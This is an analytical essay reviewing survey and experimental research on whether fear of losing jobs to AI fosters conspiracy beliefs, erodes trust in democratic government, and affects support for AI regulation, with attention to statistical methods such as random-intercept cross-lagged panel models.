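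In *Testing the socio-functional model*, Marques, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to create a feeling of precarity by asking 285 Australians to imagine living in a society where pay either kept up with the cost of living or fell behind it. Felt precarity, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 2.43 in the first group and 4.36 in the second, so participants clearly took in the scenario. But belief in plots behind the cost-of-living crisis averaged 2.52 and 2.61, a small difference (*d* = 0.10) that could easily be due to chance. Trust in the Australian government's handling of living costs also barely differed between the groups.

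This experiment is weaker evidence against the insecurity view than it first appears. Participants imagined a fictitious society and then answered questions about the real Australia, but imagined hardship gives people little reason to change their minds about their actual government. Each group also had only about 140 people, so the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about *d* = 0.33 or larger. Few people on either side of this debate expect an effect that big.

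### Belief before worry

If insecurity causes conspiracy belief, people should become insecure before they come to believe conspiracy theories. Adamus, Chayinska and colleagues (2025) tested which came first in *All you'll feel is doom and gloom*. They first looked at survey data from 17 European countries and found that people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 were more anxious about the economy. Dolan (2025), in *New study flips the script on conspiracy beliefs and economic insecurity*, reports that the link held after the researchers accounted for income and education.

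They then surveyed 925 Slovak adults three times, about eight months apart. The questions on economic anxiety included one about whether people expected to stay employed, so this is one of the few such studies to cover fear about work. People with stronger conspiracy beliefs tended to become more anxious about the economy, but economic anxiety did not significantly predict later conspiracy belief. Magdalena Adamus told Dolan that the result surprised the team so much that they looked for a coding mistake and reran the analysis.

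The surprising order makes sense given what some of the theories claim. The Slovak participants rated, for example, the statement that COVID-19 "was planned long ago to weaken the economy and cause unemployment". Anyone who believes this has a good reason to worry about their job. The same could be true of AI. A worker who comes to believe that AI companies are destroying jobs on purpose will probably fear more for their own job, and a later survey would show the fear and the belief together.

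### Stable differences between people

The Slovak result depends on a statistical method that can be misleading. Suppose Jana is always short of money and suspicious, while Peter is always financially comfortable and trusting. A researcher who surveys many people like them will find that those with money worries in October are more suspicious the following July, even though nobody has changed.

Researchers usually try to solve this with a cross-lagged panel model, which adjusts for how suspicious each person already was in October. That isn't enough, because a single answer is an imperfect guide to someone's usual opinion. Jana may have been in a good mood in October and given unusually trusting answers. Her money worries are then a clue that she is normally more suspicious, so they help predict that her answers will be more suspicious in July, even though they didn't cause the change.

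The resulting error can be as big as the effects researchers are looking for. Suppose 85% of the variation in both money worries and conspiracy belief comes from stable differences between people, and these stable differences correlate at 0.3. Suppose also that the temporary ups and downs have nothing to do with each other. In any one survey, worry and belief will then correlate at 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. An ordinary cross-lagged model will report that one standard deviation more worry raises later belief by

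0.255 × (1 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.255²) ≈ 0.04

of a standard deviation, although the true effect is zero. It will also report an equally large false effect of belief on later worry.

A newer method, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, estimates each person's usual levels of worry and suspicion. It then tests whether someone who is more worried than usual in one survey is more suspicious than usual in the next. Stable characteristics such as upbringing and personality can't produce a false effect in this model, but changes during the study, such as a divorce or a lockdown, still can.

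The choice of method changed the result in a study by Marques and colleagues, which followed 637 Australians for three months in 2023. In the ordinary model, one point more precarity predicted 0.02 of a point more conspiracy belief a month later, a statistically significant association (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.041). The newer model's estimate was larger, at 0.04, but not significant. It was much less certain because it relied only on variation within people, and about 85% of the variation in both precarity and conspiracy belief was stable. The newer model therefore doesn't rule out an effect of precarity, but it does show that the ordinary model's significant result isn't good evidence of one.

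Marques and colleagues mention other studies with the same pattern. In one of them, by Ballová Mikušková and Teličák, conspiracy belief and powerlessness seemed to increase each other in the ordinary model, but the effects were much smaller and non-significant in the newer one. This weakens the theory that job fear leads to conspiracy belief by making people feel powerless.

### The Slovak data again

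In *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations* (2025), Adamus, Šrol and colleagues applied both methods to the same 925 Slovaks, surveyed in October 2021, summer 2022 and spring 2023. This time they looked at precarity, measured as worry about one's current finances, and added trust in institutions such as the health ministry.

The study tested the theory that precarity lowers trust, which in turn increases conspiracy belief. In the ordinary model, the effect along this route was 0.000 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.003). The data better fitted a different order, in which low trust came first, then conspiracy belief, then precarity. The effect along that route was statistically significant but very small, at 0.015 of a standard deviation, and it disappeared when the researchers separated stable differences between people from changes within them.

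The newer model gave a messier picture. It included 12 possible effects of one attitude on a different attitude in the next survey, six for each interval between surveys. Five of them were statistically significant:

| Interval | Change at the earlier survey | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | Lower trust | More precarity |
| 2021 to 2022 | Lower trust | More conspiracy belief |
| 2021 to 2022 | More conspiracy belief | More precarity |
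| 2022 to 2023 | More precarity | More conspiracy belief |
| 2022 to 2023 | More conspiracy belief | Lower trust |

Five effects in 12 tests is far more than the one or so that chance would normally produce, so these attitudes probably influence each other or respond to the same events. But none of the five appeared in both intervals. The effect that the insecurity view predicts appeared only in the second, when living costs were rising quickly in much of Europe. Money worries may have had more influence then, or the result may be a fluke. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

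Conspiracy belief seems to be much more closely related to trust than to precarity. Among the stable differences between the Slovak participants, conspiracy belief correlated at −0.79 with trust but only at 0.24 with precarity. The correlation with trust is so strong that the questions about trust and conspiracy belief may largely measure the same attitude.

The three papers from Slovakia are closer to one study than to three. The economic anxiety article and the precarity article use the same participants and some of the same questions, and *Institutional Distrust*, by Merva, Šrol and Čavojová, draws on the same project. Only about half of the 1,838 people in the first survey completed all three surveys, although those who dropped out didn't differ significantly in precarity, trust or conspiracy belief.

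### Other people, followed for months or years

Marques and colleagues ran a second, longer study during the cost-of-living crisis, with 832 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Every month for almost a year, participants reported their money worries and whether they thought the crisis was a government plot to control the public. This belief is a closer match to the AI question than beliefs about COVID-19, because the supposed plot explains the hardship participants were worried about.

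Fox and colleagues surveyed 970 people in the same three countries in seven monthly waves, starting in October 2022. They asked about anxiety, depression and stress, and about 11 conspiracy theories. They also counted stressful events in the past month, such as being unemployed and looking for work.

The table gives the results from the models that separate stable differences between people from changes within a person, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The studies used different scales, so the sizes of their estimates aren't directly comparable.

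| Study and measure | Effect on later conspiracy belief | Effect of conspiracy belief on the later measure |
|---|---|---|
| Marques and colleagues, precarity over 3 months | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.13 to 0.09) |
| Marques and colleagues, precarity over 11 months | 0.025 (−0.003 to 0.054) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.02) |
| Fox and colleagues, anxiety | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.05) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.15) |
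| Fox and colleagues, depression | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.06) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.12) |
| Fox and colleagues, perceived stress | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) |
| Fox and colleagues, stressful events | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |

Only the effect of anxiety on conspiracy belief was statistically significant, and only barely (*p* = 0.042). It stopped being significant when Fox and colleagues used a method that makes fewer assumptions about how the answers are distributed. They had also tested 15 hypotheses. If all 15 had been false and the tests independent, the chance of at least one significant result would have been about 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

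Most of the estimates are in the direction the insecurity view predicts, so a very small effect is quite possible. In the year-long study, people rated their money worries and their belief in the government plot from 1 to 5. If the estimate of 0.025 is correct, someone whose money worries jumped from 2 to 5 would move about 0.08 of a point towards believing in the plot by the following month. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the change would be only about 0.16 of a point.

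These results might still be compatible with Van Prooijen's theory, in which fear leads to conspiracy belief only when people have a hostile group to suspect. Fox and colleagues tested this using the conspiracy theory that China created COVID-19 as a weapon and released it intentionally. Stress had practically no effect on belief in this conspiracy theory, whether or not participants felt threatened by the Chinese government. Fox and colleagues suggest this is because feeling stressed or anxious gives a person no evidence about whether a theory is true.

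They also describe two studies that Liekefett, Christ and Becker published in 2023. One followed 405 people over two months, and the other followed 1,012 people over a longer period. Neither anxiety nor a sense of existential threat led to more conspiracy belief in either study. In the larger one, the estimated effect of anxiety was close to zero, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations. In the smaller study, people whose conspiracy beliefs increased later became more anxious and felt more threatened, but the larger study didn't confirm this. Loneliness doesn't seem to come before or after conspiracy belief, according to Marques and colleagues' summary of *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?* (2025).

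The best evidence for the insecurity view comes from New Zealand. In *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) used four annual surveys of 55,269 participants and separated stable differences between people from changes within each person. When people felt less in control of their lives than usual, or less accepted by others, they were slightly more inclined to believe in conspiracies a year later. Conspiracy belief also preceded feeling less in control, so each may contribute to the other.

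These effects are small, and in a sample this large even very weak effects can be statistically significant. The questions are also a problem. Albath and colleagues measured conspiracy belief with a single statement that official versions of major events often hide the truth, and one of their two statements about control was that other people have too much power over important parts of one's life. Someone who had just lived through New Zealand's pandemic restrictions might agree with both for the same reason. One result contradicts the needs account, since people who found more meaning in life than usual also became more inclined to believe in conspiracies. *Chronic unmet psychological needs are linked to stronger conspiracy beliefs* (Dolan, 2025) suggests that some people may find purpose in uncovering what they think are hidden truths.

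### Slow effects and sudden shocks

Separating out stable differences also removes any effect that insecurity had before the study began. Someone who grew up poor and saw institutions fail their family may have become suspicious as a result and stayed that way. These models count both the insecurity and the suspicion as part of that person's usual level, so they can't detect that one caused the other.

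Fox and colleagues accept that stable distress might have such an effect but don't find it very plausible, because distressed people are only slightly more likely than others to believe conspiracy theories. The stable differences could also have many other causes. *The concomitants of conspiracy concerns* (Freeman and Bentall, 2017) reports that about 27% of people in a representative American survey of 5,645 were convinced there was a conspiracy behind many things in the world. These people were more likely to have low incomes and to be outside the labour force, but also to be male, unmarried and less educated. Being outside the labour force isn't the same as having lost a job, since it includes retired people and full-time parents.

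If insecurity takes decades to make people suspicious, the recent increase in fear about AI would produce few new believers for a long time. The annual surveys in New Zealand suggest that a loss of control might have a small effect within a year.

Sudden shocks are a more serious gap in the evidence, because most participants' lives didn't change much during these studies. In Fox and colleagues' surveys, people reported fewer than one of the 12 stressful events per month on average, and losing a job counted the same as any other event on the list. The studies by Marques and colleagues and by Fox and colleagues also relied on volunteers from an online research platform, more than three-quarters of whom had education beyond secondary school. These results are good evidence that ordinary changes in finances and mood don't change conspiracy beliefs much, but they are a weak basis for predicting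 what would happen if a company replaced an entire department with AI.

### Experiments on suspicion of AI

Zhao and colleagues ran four studies of conspiracy beliefs about AI itself, with 1,897 participants, to find out which features of an AI system make people suspicious of it. In three of the studies, they described a fictional AI system to participants and randomly varied two details.

The shopping scenario varied whether the app's recommendation system, ShopWise, needed users' instructions and whether it served the interests of its users or the app's developers. In the banking scenario, a chat assistant called ChatBanker helped customers and gave financial advice. This scenario varied whether ChatBanker needed information from the customer and whether it served the customer or the bank.

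Participants then rated conspiracy theories about the system from 1 to 7. In the first shopping experiment, the averages for the less and more independent systems differed by 0.91 and the typical spread of scores was about 1.54, so *d* = 0.91 / 1.54, or about 0.6. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives these results:

| Experiment | Needs users' input | Acts without it | *d* | Serves users | Serves the company | *d* |
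|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, US (400 people) | 2.83 | 3.74 | 0.59 | 2.97 | 3.61 | 0.41 |
| Banking, US (400 people) | 2.59 | 3.13 | 0.35 | 2.60 | 3.10 | 0.33 |
| Shopping, US and China (797 people) | 2.73 | 3.43 | 0.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 | 0.47 |

These effects are much larger than those in the research on control and precarity, and they appeared in every experiment. A more independent system made participants disagree less with the conspiracy theories, but their average rating never reached 4, the midpoint of the scale. Whose interests the system served mattered much more in China than in the United States, although Americans were more suspicious overall.

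The results show that descriptions of AI affect suspicion, but it is less clear that participants were being irrational. Someone who reads that an app acts without instructions and serves its developers has learned something relevant to whether the app might misuse their data. Participants may have become more suspicious because they had been given a reason to. The results therefore fit the view that much suspicion is reasonable at least as well as the view that frightened people invent plots.

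Zhao and colleagues' first study, a survey of 300 Americans, is more relevant to insecurity. Conspiracy belief correlated at 0.53 with feeling powerless because of AI, at 0.59 with feeling personally threatened by it and at 0.63 with seeing it as a threat to society. These correlations are three to four times the average of 0.16 that Biddlestone and colleagues found for existential motives, probably in part because the survey's questions about fear and conspiracies both concerned AI.

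People who thought AI was more autonomous also held stronger conspiracy beliefs (*r* = 0.32). Zhao and colleagues found that perceived threat to society accounted for part of this association, but powerlessness and personal threat didn't significantly account for any of it. They suggest that this is because conspiracy theories usually concern harm to a whole group. If they are right, forecasts of mass unemployment could matter more to conspiracy belief than fear for one's own job. Far more Americans expect the country to lose jobs than fear losing their own.

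I wouldn't be accurate to conclude that powerlessness is irrelevant, however.

This test concerned only why people who see AI as autonomous are more suspicious. Powerlessness could explain little of that link because it was only weakly related to perceived autonomy (*r* = 0.19). Powerlessness also correlated at 0.66 with perceived threat to society, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The results for threat to society also varied across the later experiments. In the first shopping experiment, it helped to explain the effect of autonomy but not the effect of whose interests the system served. In the banking experiment, it helped to explain only the second effect. It helped to explain both in the last experiment and when Zhao and colleagues combined all their data.

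None of these experiments changed whether participants expected to lose their jobs. In the work by Zhao and colleagues, the autonomous system mainly threatened privacy, and they suggest job replacement as a threat for future research to study. People can also agree with their statements about surveillance without believing in a secret plot.

Lin and colleagues' survey in Türkiye measured AI job anxiety and AI conspiracy belief in the same people, but only once. It found a strong correlation, which could mean that job fear leads to conspiracy belief, that conspiracy belief leads to job fear, or that the two scales partly measure the same worry.

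### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether AI job fear causes conspiracy belief, researchers would have to begin surveying workers before layoffs start. They could recruit several thousand workers in occupations that AI threatens to different degrees and survey them every month or two for several years. They would ask separately about fear for one's own job, for one's occupation and for the country's economy, since these may have different effects.

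The questions about conspiracy belief would have to describe a secret, malevolent plot, such as AI companies destroying jobs to make people dependent on the state. Separate questions would cover open lobbying, known surveillance and forecasts of job losses. Otherwise, a worker who had only become more pessimistic or better informed would look like a new conspiracy believer.

Some of the workers would eventually lose their jobs to AI. The most useful cases would be closures of whole departments, because suspicious employees would then be no more likely to lose their jobs than trusting colleagues. Researchers could compare these workers' conspiracy beliefs before and after the closure with those of similar workers at firms that made no cuts.

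Researchers could test whether insecurity causes conspiracy belief by protecting some workers' livelihoods at random, since threatening them at random would be unethical. For example, a charity that could afford to insure the wages of only half the workers who applied could choose them by lottery. If insecurity does cause conspiracy belief, the winners should become less suspicious than the losers. A privately funded scheme would be a better test than a public one, since people might trust the government more simply because it had given them something. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.1, researchers would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or roughly 1,570 people in each group.

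The same study could test the competing explanations if it also recorded participants' party, their news sources and the dates of major events. If leaders matter most, belief should rise after a politician they trust makes an accusation, even among people whose jobs are safe. If people are mostly responding to evidence, suspicion should rise after revelations such as a leaked bill or a concealed breach, and should be strongest about the company involved. If insecurity makes people more receptive to leaders, the accusation should persuade more of the workers who just lost their jobs than of their equally partisan colleagues who kept theirs.

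## Does fear of job loss to AI weaken trust in democratic government?

Fear of losing work to AI could damage a government's legitimacy without making people believe in a conspiracy. A bookkeeper who expects AI to take over most bookkeeping may conclude that the government has failed to protect bookkeepers. Experiments support this direct link from job fear to lost legitimacy better than they support the link from job fear to conspiracy belief. However, the experiments changed what people read about jobs in general, which isn't the same as making them afraid for their own.

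### Two futures for AI and jobs

In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) first analyzed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged on technology issues. These associations held after the researchers adjusted for technology-related, political and sociodemographic factors.

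The belief was quite mild. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives the average answer as 3.16 on a five-point scale and calls this well above the midpoint, but the midpoint is 3. Tognetti (2026), in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*, dates the survey to April and May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, and opinion may have hardened since then. In the 37-country Pew survey of 2026, Lippert found pessimism about AI's effect on economic inequality as well as on jobs.

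Unhappiness with democracy could also make people expect politicians to let AI destroy jobs, so Granulo and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments. They used nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. An earlier preprint had only one experiment, with 400 Americans. Each participant read about a future in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or created more than it eliminated. In both countries, those who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

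The same result in two countries is unlikely to be a fluke, but the effect could still be small. If each experiment had two groups of about 600, a difference of only *d* = 0.11 would have been statistically significant. ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" without giving a figure or naming the outcome, so the phrase is poor evidence that stories about job losses seriously damage democracy.

### Which text moved people?

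Granulo and colleagues compared the two futures only with each other, so we can't tell from their result which text changed people's answers. Suppose trust averages 50 out of 100 among people who have read neither text. A five-point difference between the two groups could mean that the text about job losses lowered trust to 45, or that the text about job creation raised it to 55. The second possibility is quite plausible, since people who already expect AI to destroy jobs learn little from reading that it will.

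The results also call for caution because participants were responding to an imagined future, and some may have been predicting how they would feel in it rather than reporting a change in their trust today. They also answered in the same session, while the text was fresh in their minds. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a press release from Granulo's university in Munich, describes a causal link between the belief that AI destroys jobs and lower participation in political debates, but the experiments provide evidence about people's willingness to take part, not about whether they do.

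It is also unclear why trust fell, because the study didn't examine the psychological mechanisms, according to a press release from the University of Vienna, where Raff and Fuchs work. Some participants may have thought the government would be useless in a crisis, and others may have suspected that politicians were secretly helping AI companies. The experiments therefore suggest that expected job losses can lower trust, but they can't show how much of the effect happened without conspiracy beliefs.

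### An experiment with a neutral group

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) did include people who read nothing. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician. In one version, the politician said that automation and AI would create jobs and promised to promote the technology. In another, he or she said that they would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. In the third, the politician said that the outcome was uncertain and promised to do both.

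Among people who read neither statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The larger effect of bad news makes it more likely that bad news also partly explains the results of Granulo and colleagues' experiments. But wanting politicians to act is very different from distrusting them, and could even be a sign of confidence in them.

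The results on political engagement are harder to reconcile. About 45% of the people who read nothing were willing to sign a petition about AI. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 points, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect (an estimated increase of 0.8 points). Readers of the pessimistic statement were about 3.8 points more willing to sign than readers of the optimistic one. Granulo and colleagues instead found that people who read about job losses were less willing to engage politically. Perhaps the promise to protect workers gave Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic readers something to support. Signing a petition also takes much less effort than most other kinds of political engagement.

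Battiston and colleagues compared what participants said they would do with what they did. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one of the petitions, but only 320 people, about 3%, signed on the website. About one in 15 of those who said they would sign did so. This gap is a good reason not to treat a reported willingness to engage as a forecast of political behaviour.

The effects on policy preferences also didn't last. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which may have outweighed the effect of a short text. Weekly stories about AI layoffs might have a more lasting effect than a single statement, but people might also get used to them.

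### Worry about the country without worry about oneself

Battiston and colleagues' statements seem to have changed people's opinions about society, but none significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. Granulo and colleagues may have found the same kind of reaction, because their texts also described the overall number of jobs.

It is surprisingly hard to make people fear for their own jobs by telling them about AI. UC Merced describes an experiment in which participants read that experts expected machines to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses. The researchers varied the date of the forecast, and a control group received no date. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than forecasts of imminent disruption.

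In *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) exposed some of 1,041 working-age people in the UK to generative AI. Those exposed became more positive about the technology and didn't feel at greater personal risk, yet they placed themselves further to the left and gave more support to progressive social policy. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that concern for society mattered more than self-interest.

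These findings make the direct link more plausible in one respect, because if people judge a government by what they expect to happen to the country, AI could lower trust even among those whose jobs are safe. But the findings also mean that the experiments barely test the effect of personal fear. Testing that requires studying people who are worried about their own jobs.

### Insecure employees in Britain

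Van Hootegem and colleagues tested whether job insecurity makes people cynical about politics by making them feel unfairly treated. Many employees expect security in return for loyalty and effort. An employee who fears dismissal may feel that the employer has broken this bargain and look for someone to blame. A recession or a change in technology is hard to blame, so the employee may become angry at politicians who could have protected workers and didn't.

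The researchers surveyed British employees up to three times, four months apart, starting in June 2016. They measured job insecurity with statements such as "I think I might lose my job in the future", and unfairness with statements about putting a lot into an organisation and getting little appreciation back. One of the three statements about political cynicism was that there is no sense in voting because the parties do what they want anyway. De Witte and colleagues used almost the same statement in Flanders to measure political powerlessness, so the two concepts overlap.

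Among the 857 employees analyzed, those with less secure jobs tended to feel more unfairly treated later, and those who felt unfairly treated tended to become more cynical. The model adjusted for age, sex, education and type of contract. The effect through unfairness was statistically significant but tiny, with one extra point of job insecurity on a five-point scale linked to 0.01 of a point more cynicism eight months later (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.019).

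The effect of job insecurity on cynicism that didn't pass through unfairness was −0.05 and not significant. Adding the effect through unfairness gives a total of about −0.04. The study is therefore evidence for one possible route from insecurity to cynicism, but it doesn't show that insecure employees became more cynical overall. Van Hootegem and colleagues also used an ordinary cross-lagged model, so lasting differences between people could explain an effect this small.

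Average cynicism and job insecurity barely changed during the study, even though Britain voted to leave the European Union in the month it began. Cynicism averaged 2.90 in the first survey, 2.85 in the second and 2.86 in the third. The researchers excluded the 20 people who became unemployed or retired, because they were interested in employees, so the study covers the fear of losing a job but not job loss itself.

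Other research has linked job insecurity to lower political trust. *Uncertain Jobs, Certain Votes?* (Vesper and Zacher, 2026) reviews this work and describes the political scientist Andrew Wroe's theory that citizens support democracy partly in exchange for economic stability and secure work. On this theory, a government that allows AI to wipe out occupations has broken its side of an unwritten contract. People may blame it even if it did nothing to cause the losses.

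### Job insecurity and the far right

Vesper and Zacher studied 710 people after the 2024 elections in Brandenburg, Saxony and Thuringia, three states in the former East Germany. Job insecurity had no significant relationship with voting for the right or identifying with it, while low trust in politicians was strongly related to both. They had expected insecure workers to be more likely to vote for right-wing parties, including the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). The reasoning was that insecure workers who feel let down by mainstream politicians might turn to populist parties, which claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite.

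Earlier studies have found different political effects of job insecurity. Vesper and Zacher report that Geishecker and Siedler found, in 17 years of German data, that East Germans with insecure jobs were 90% more likely than those with secure jobs to identify with far-right parties. This is a relative difference, so if 2% of secure workers identified with such a party, 3.8% of insecure workers would. In a study of France, Germany, Greece and Spain, Gomez and colleagues found that job insecurity increased support for the radical left but not the radical right. They argue that losing a job threatens people's income more than their status, which makes redistribution attractive.

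Research on AI itself is just as divided. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support the left or the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right. It suggests that many exposed workers expect AI to raise their productivity and pay, so they see less need for redistribution. By contrast, *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* found, in data from 26 European countries, that workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical right parties.

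Part of this disagreement may come from differences in how studies measure exposure to AI. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* counts an occupation as exposed if its tasks overlap with what AI patents describe. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a review, notes that models differ widely in which occupations they forecast to be vulnerable. *Automation risks versus skill requirements* also reports that people in occupations that demand more skill are less inclined to vote for the radical right. Since AI can do many of the tasks in skilled office jobs, the effects of exposure and skill are easy to confuse in a study that doesn't fully separate them.

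More importantly, exposure to AI doesn't measure fear of it. A programmer whose work overlaps heavily with AI may expect a raise, while a warehouse worker with low exposure may fear losing their job. Voters who fear AI may also have had no obvious party to support. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation hardly featured in the programmes of the two main parties in the United States, Germany or Italy. They cite earlier work by Borwein and colleagues, in which candidates gained less from promising to protect workers against automation and AI than from similar promises about offshoring. If a major party starts to campaign against AI job losses, existing studies may become a poor guide to how people vote.

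### Poor performance and no right to rule

A voter can be furious about how a government handles AI and still accept its right to make the rules. Such a voter might support the opposition at the next election and obey the law in the meantime. Someone who rejects that right would think that even the government's sensible laws deserve no obedience. This rejection is much more dangerous to AI governance than anger over policy, because better policies or new ministers may not change it.

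The studies of job fear mostly measured judgments of performance. The title of Granulo and colleagues' article refers to democratic legitimacy, but they measured satisfaction with democracy, trust in it and willingness to engage. People can be dissatisfied with democracy because they want it to be more democratic. A sharp loss of trust might eventually lead people to reject a government's authority, but none of these studies measured whether participants would still accept its decisions.

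Van Hootegem and colleagues came closer with their statement about voting, because elections give parties a weak claim to rule if they do what they want whatever the voters say. But an employee can agree with that statement out of frustration and still vote, pay taxes and follow the law. Votes for the AfD are also ambiguous, since some supporters may want to replace a bad government and others may despise the whole system.

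The demand for intervention in Battiston and colleagues' experiment suggests that participants did not reject political authority, since people who thought politicians had no right to make rules about AI would be unlikely to ask them for more. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected AI to have a range of negative economic effects, such as fewer jobs and lower wages. These respondents tended to favour taxing and regulating AI, so they too were asking the government to use its authority.

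### Testing acceptance of AI rules

Even a proven loss of trust in democracy wouldn't show that people had stopped accepting AI governance. They might trust parliament less and still welcome an AI regulator, especially one they saw as independent of politicians. Or they might come to distrust only the AI regulator, for example because they thought it worked for AI companies.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by repeating Granulo and colleagues' experiment with a neutral group and asking about several authorities. Suppose 60% of the neutral group accept the decisions of an AI regulator and 70% accept those of a food safety regulator, compared with 50% and 67% of people who read about job losses. Acceptance would then be ten points lower for the AI regulator and three points lower for the food safety regulator, and the seven-point difference would be specific to AI governance.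 If acceptance were ten points lower for both, the AI regulator's loss would be part of a general decline.

Survey respondents asked whether they trust a regulator may answer according to whether they like its policies. A better question would describe a ruling the respondent opposes, such as permission for a company to sell an AI system that replaces clerks, and ask whether everyone should still have to respect it. Someone who says yes accepts the regulator's authority despite disliking the result. Researchers should also include a ruling against an AI company, since some people object to regulation rather than to job losses.

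Real layoffs would provide a stronger test than any text. Researchers could compare towns where employers replaced staff with AI to similar towns where employers moved the same kind of work abroad, surveying residents before and after. If trust in government fell equally in both, the cause would be job loss in general. If acceptance of AI rules fell further in the towns with AI layoffs, and the gap lasted a year, that would be good evidence that AI job losses weaken AI governance in particular. The researchers would also need to ask about conspiracy theories, to find out whether people had lost faith in the rules because the rules had not protected them or because they thought someone had rigged the rules.

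## Do conspiracy beliefs raise or lower support for AI safety rules?

A conspiracy theory about AI can raise or lower support for safety rules, depending on whom it accuses. Someone who thinks AI companies are plotting against the public has good reason to want strict rules for them. Someone who thinks the government is also involved may want the same rules but expect officials to write them badly or enforce them unfairly. Someone who thinks AI safety is itself a conspiracy would likely oppose the rules as the conspirators' goal.

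No national poll has measured belief in these theories, so polls about distrust have to serve as an indirect test. They show whether people who expect little from companies or government still want rules.

### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one conducted before the summer and one in June and July. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) also found large majorities in favor of more regulation. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults how confident they were in the government to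 regulate AI and in companies to develop it responsibly.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul | Same | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Navigator Research, Oct | Wants more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
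| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, Oct | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 67% | 74% | – | 61% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb | Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | – | 53% |

Many people must want rules from a government they don't trust to make them. If 80% of Democrats think the government has done too little and 74% lack confidence in it, at least 54% of Democrats hold both opinions (80 + 74 − 100). They may think a poor regulator is better than none. They may also be criticising the Trump administration, because anyone who answers "too little" judges its record as well as stating a policy preference. When Navigator asked what people wanted without asking them to rate the government, the gap between the parties was 13 points,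 compared with 22 in Annenberg's summer survey.

Confidence in the regulator also depends heavily on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. A fixed tendency to suspect plots couldn't make the two parties move in opposite directions within two years. The change fits Imhoff and colleagues' finding about parties out of power, although here the suspicion appears on the left.

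Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans don't trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when they develop data centers, while 59% say the same of the national government. They call distrust of the companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, but don't report how strong the relationship is.

When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% the AI companies, while 17% trusted none of the options. Suspicion of companies and government therefore seems to affect who people want in charge much more than whether they want rules.

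### Trust in companies and trust in government

A survey from 2023 allows a closer look, because it measured trust and policy preferences in the same people. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the answers of 1,099 US adults. They measured support for slowing AI development, through campaigns or regulation, and support for banning certain advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. After adjusting for demographics and for how often people encountered AI, they found these associations, in standard deviations:

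| One standard deviation more | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 |

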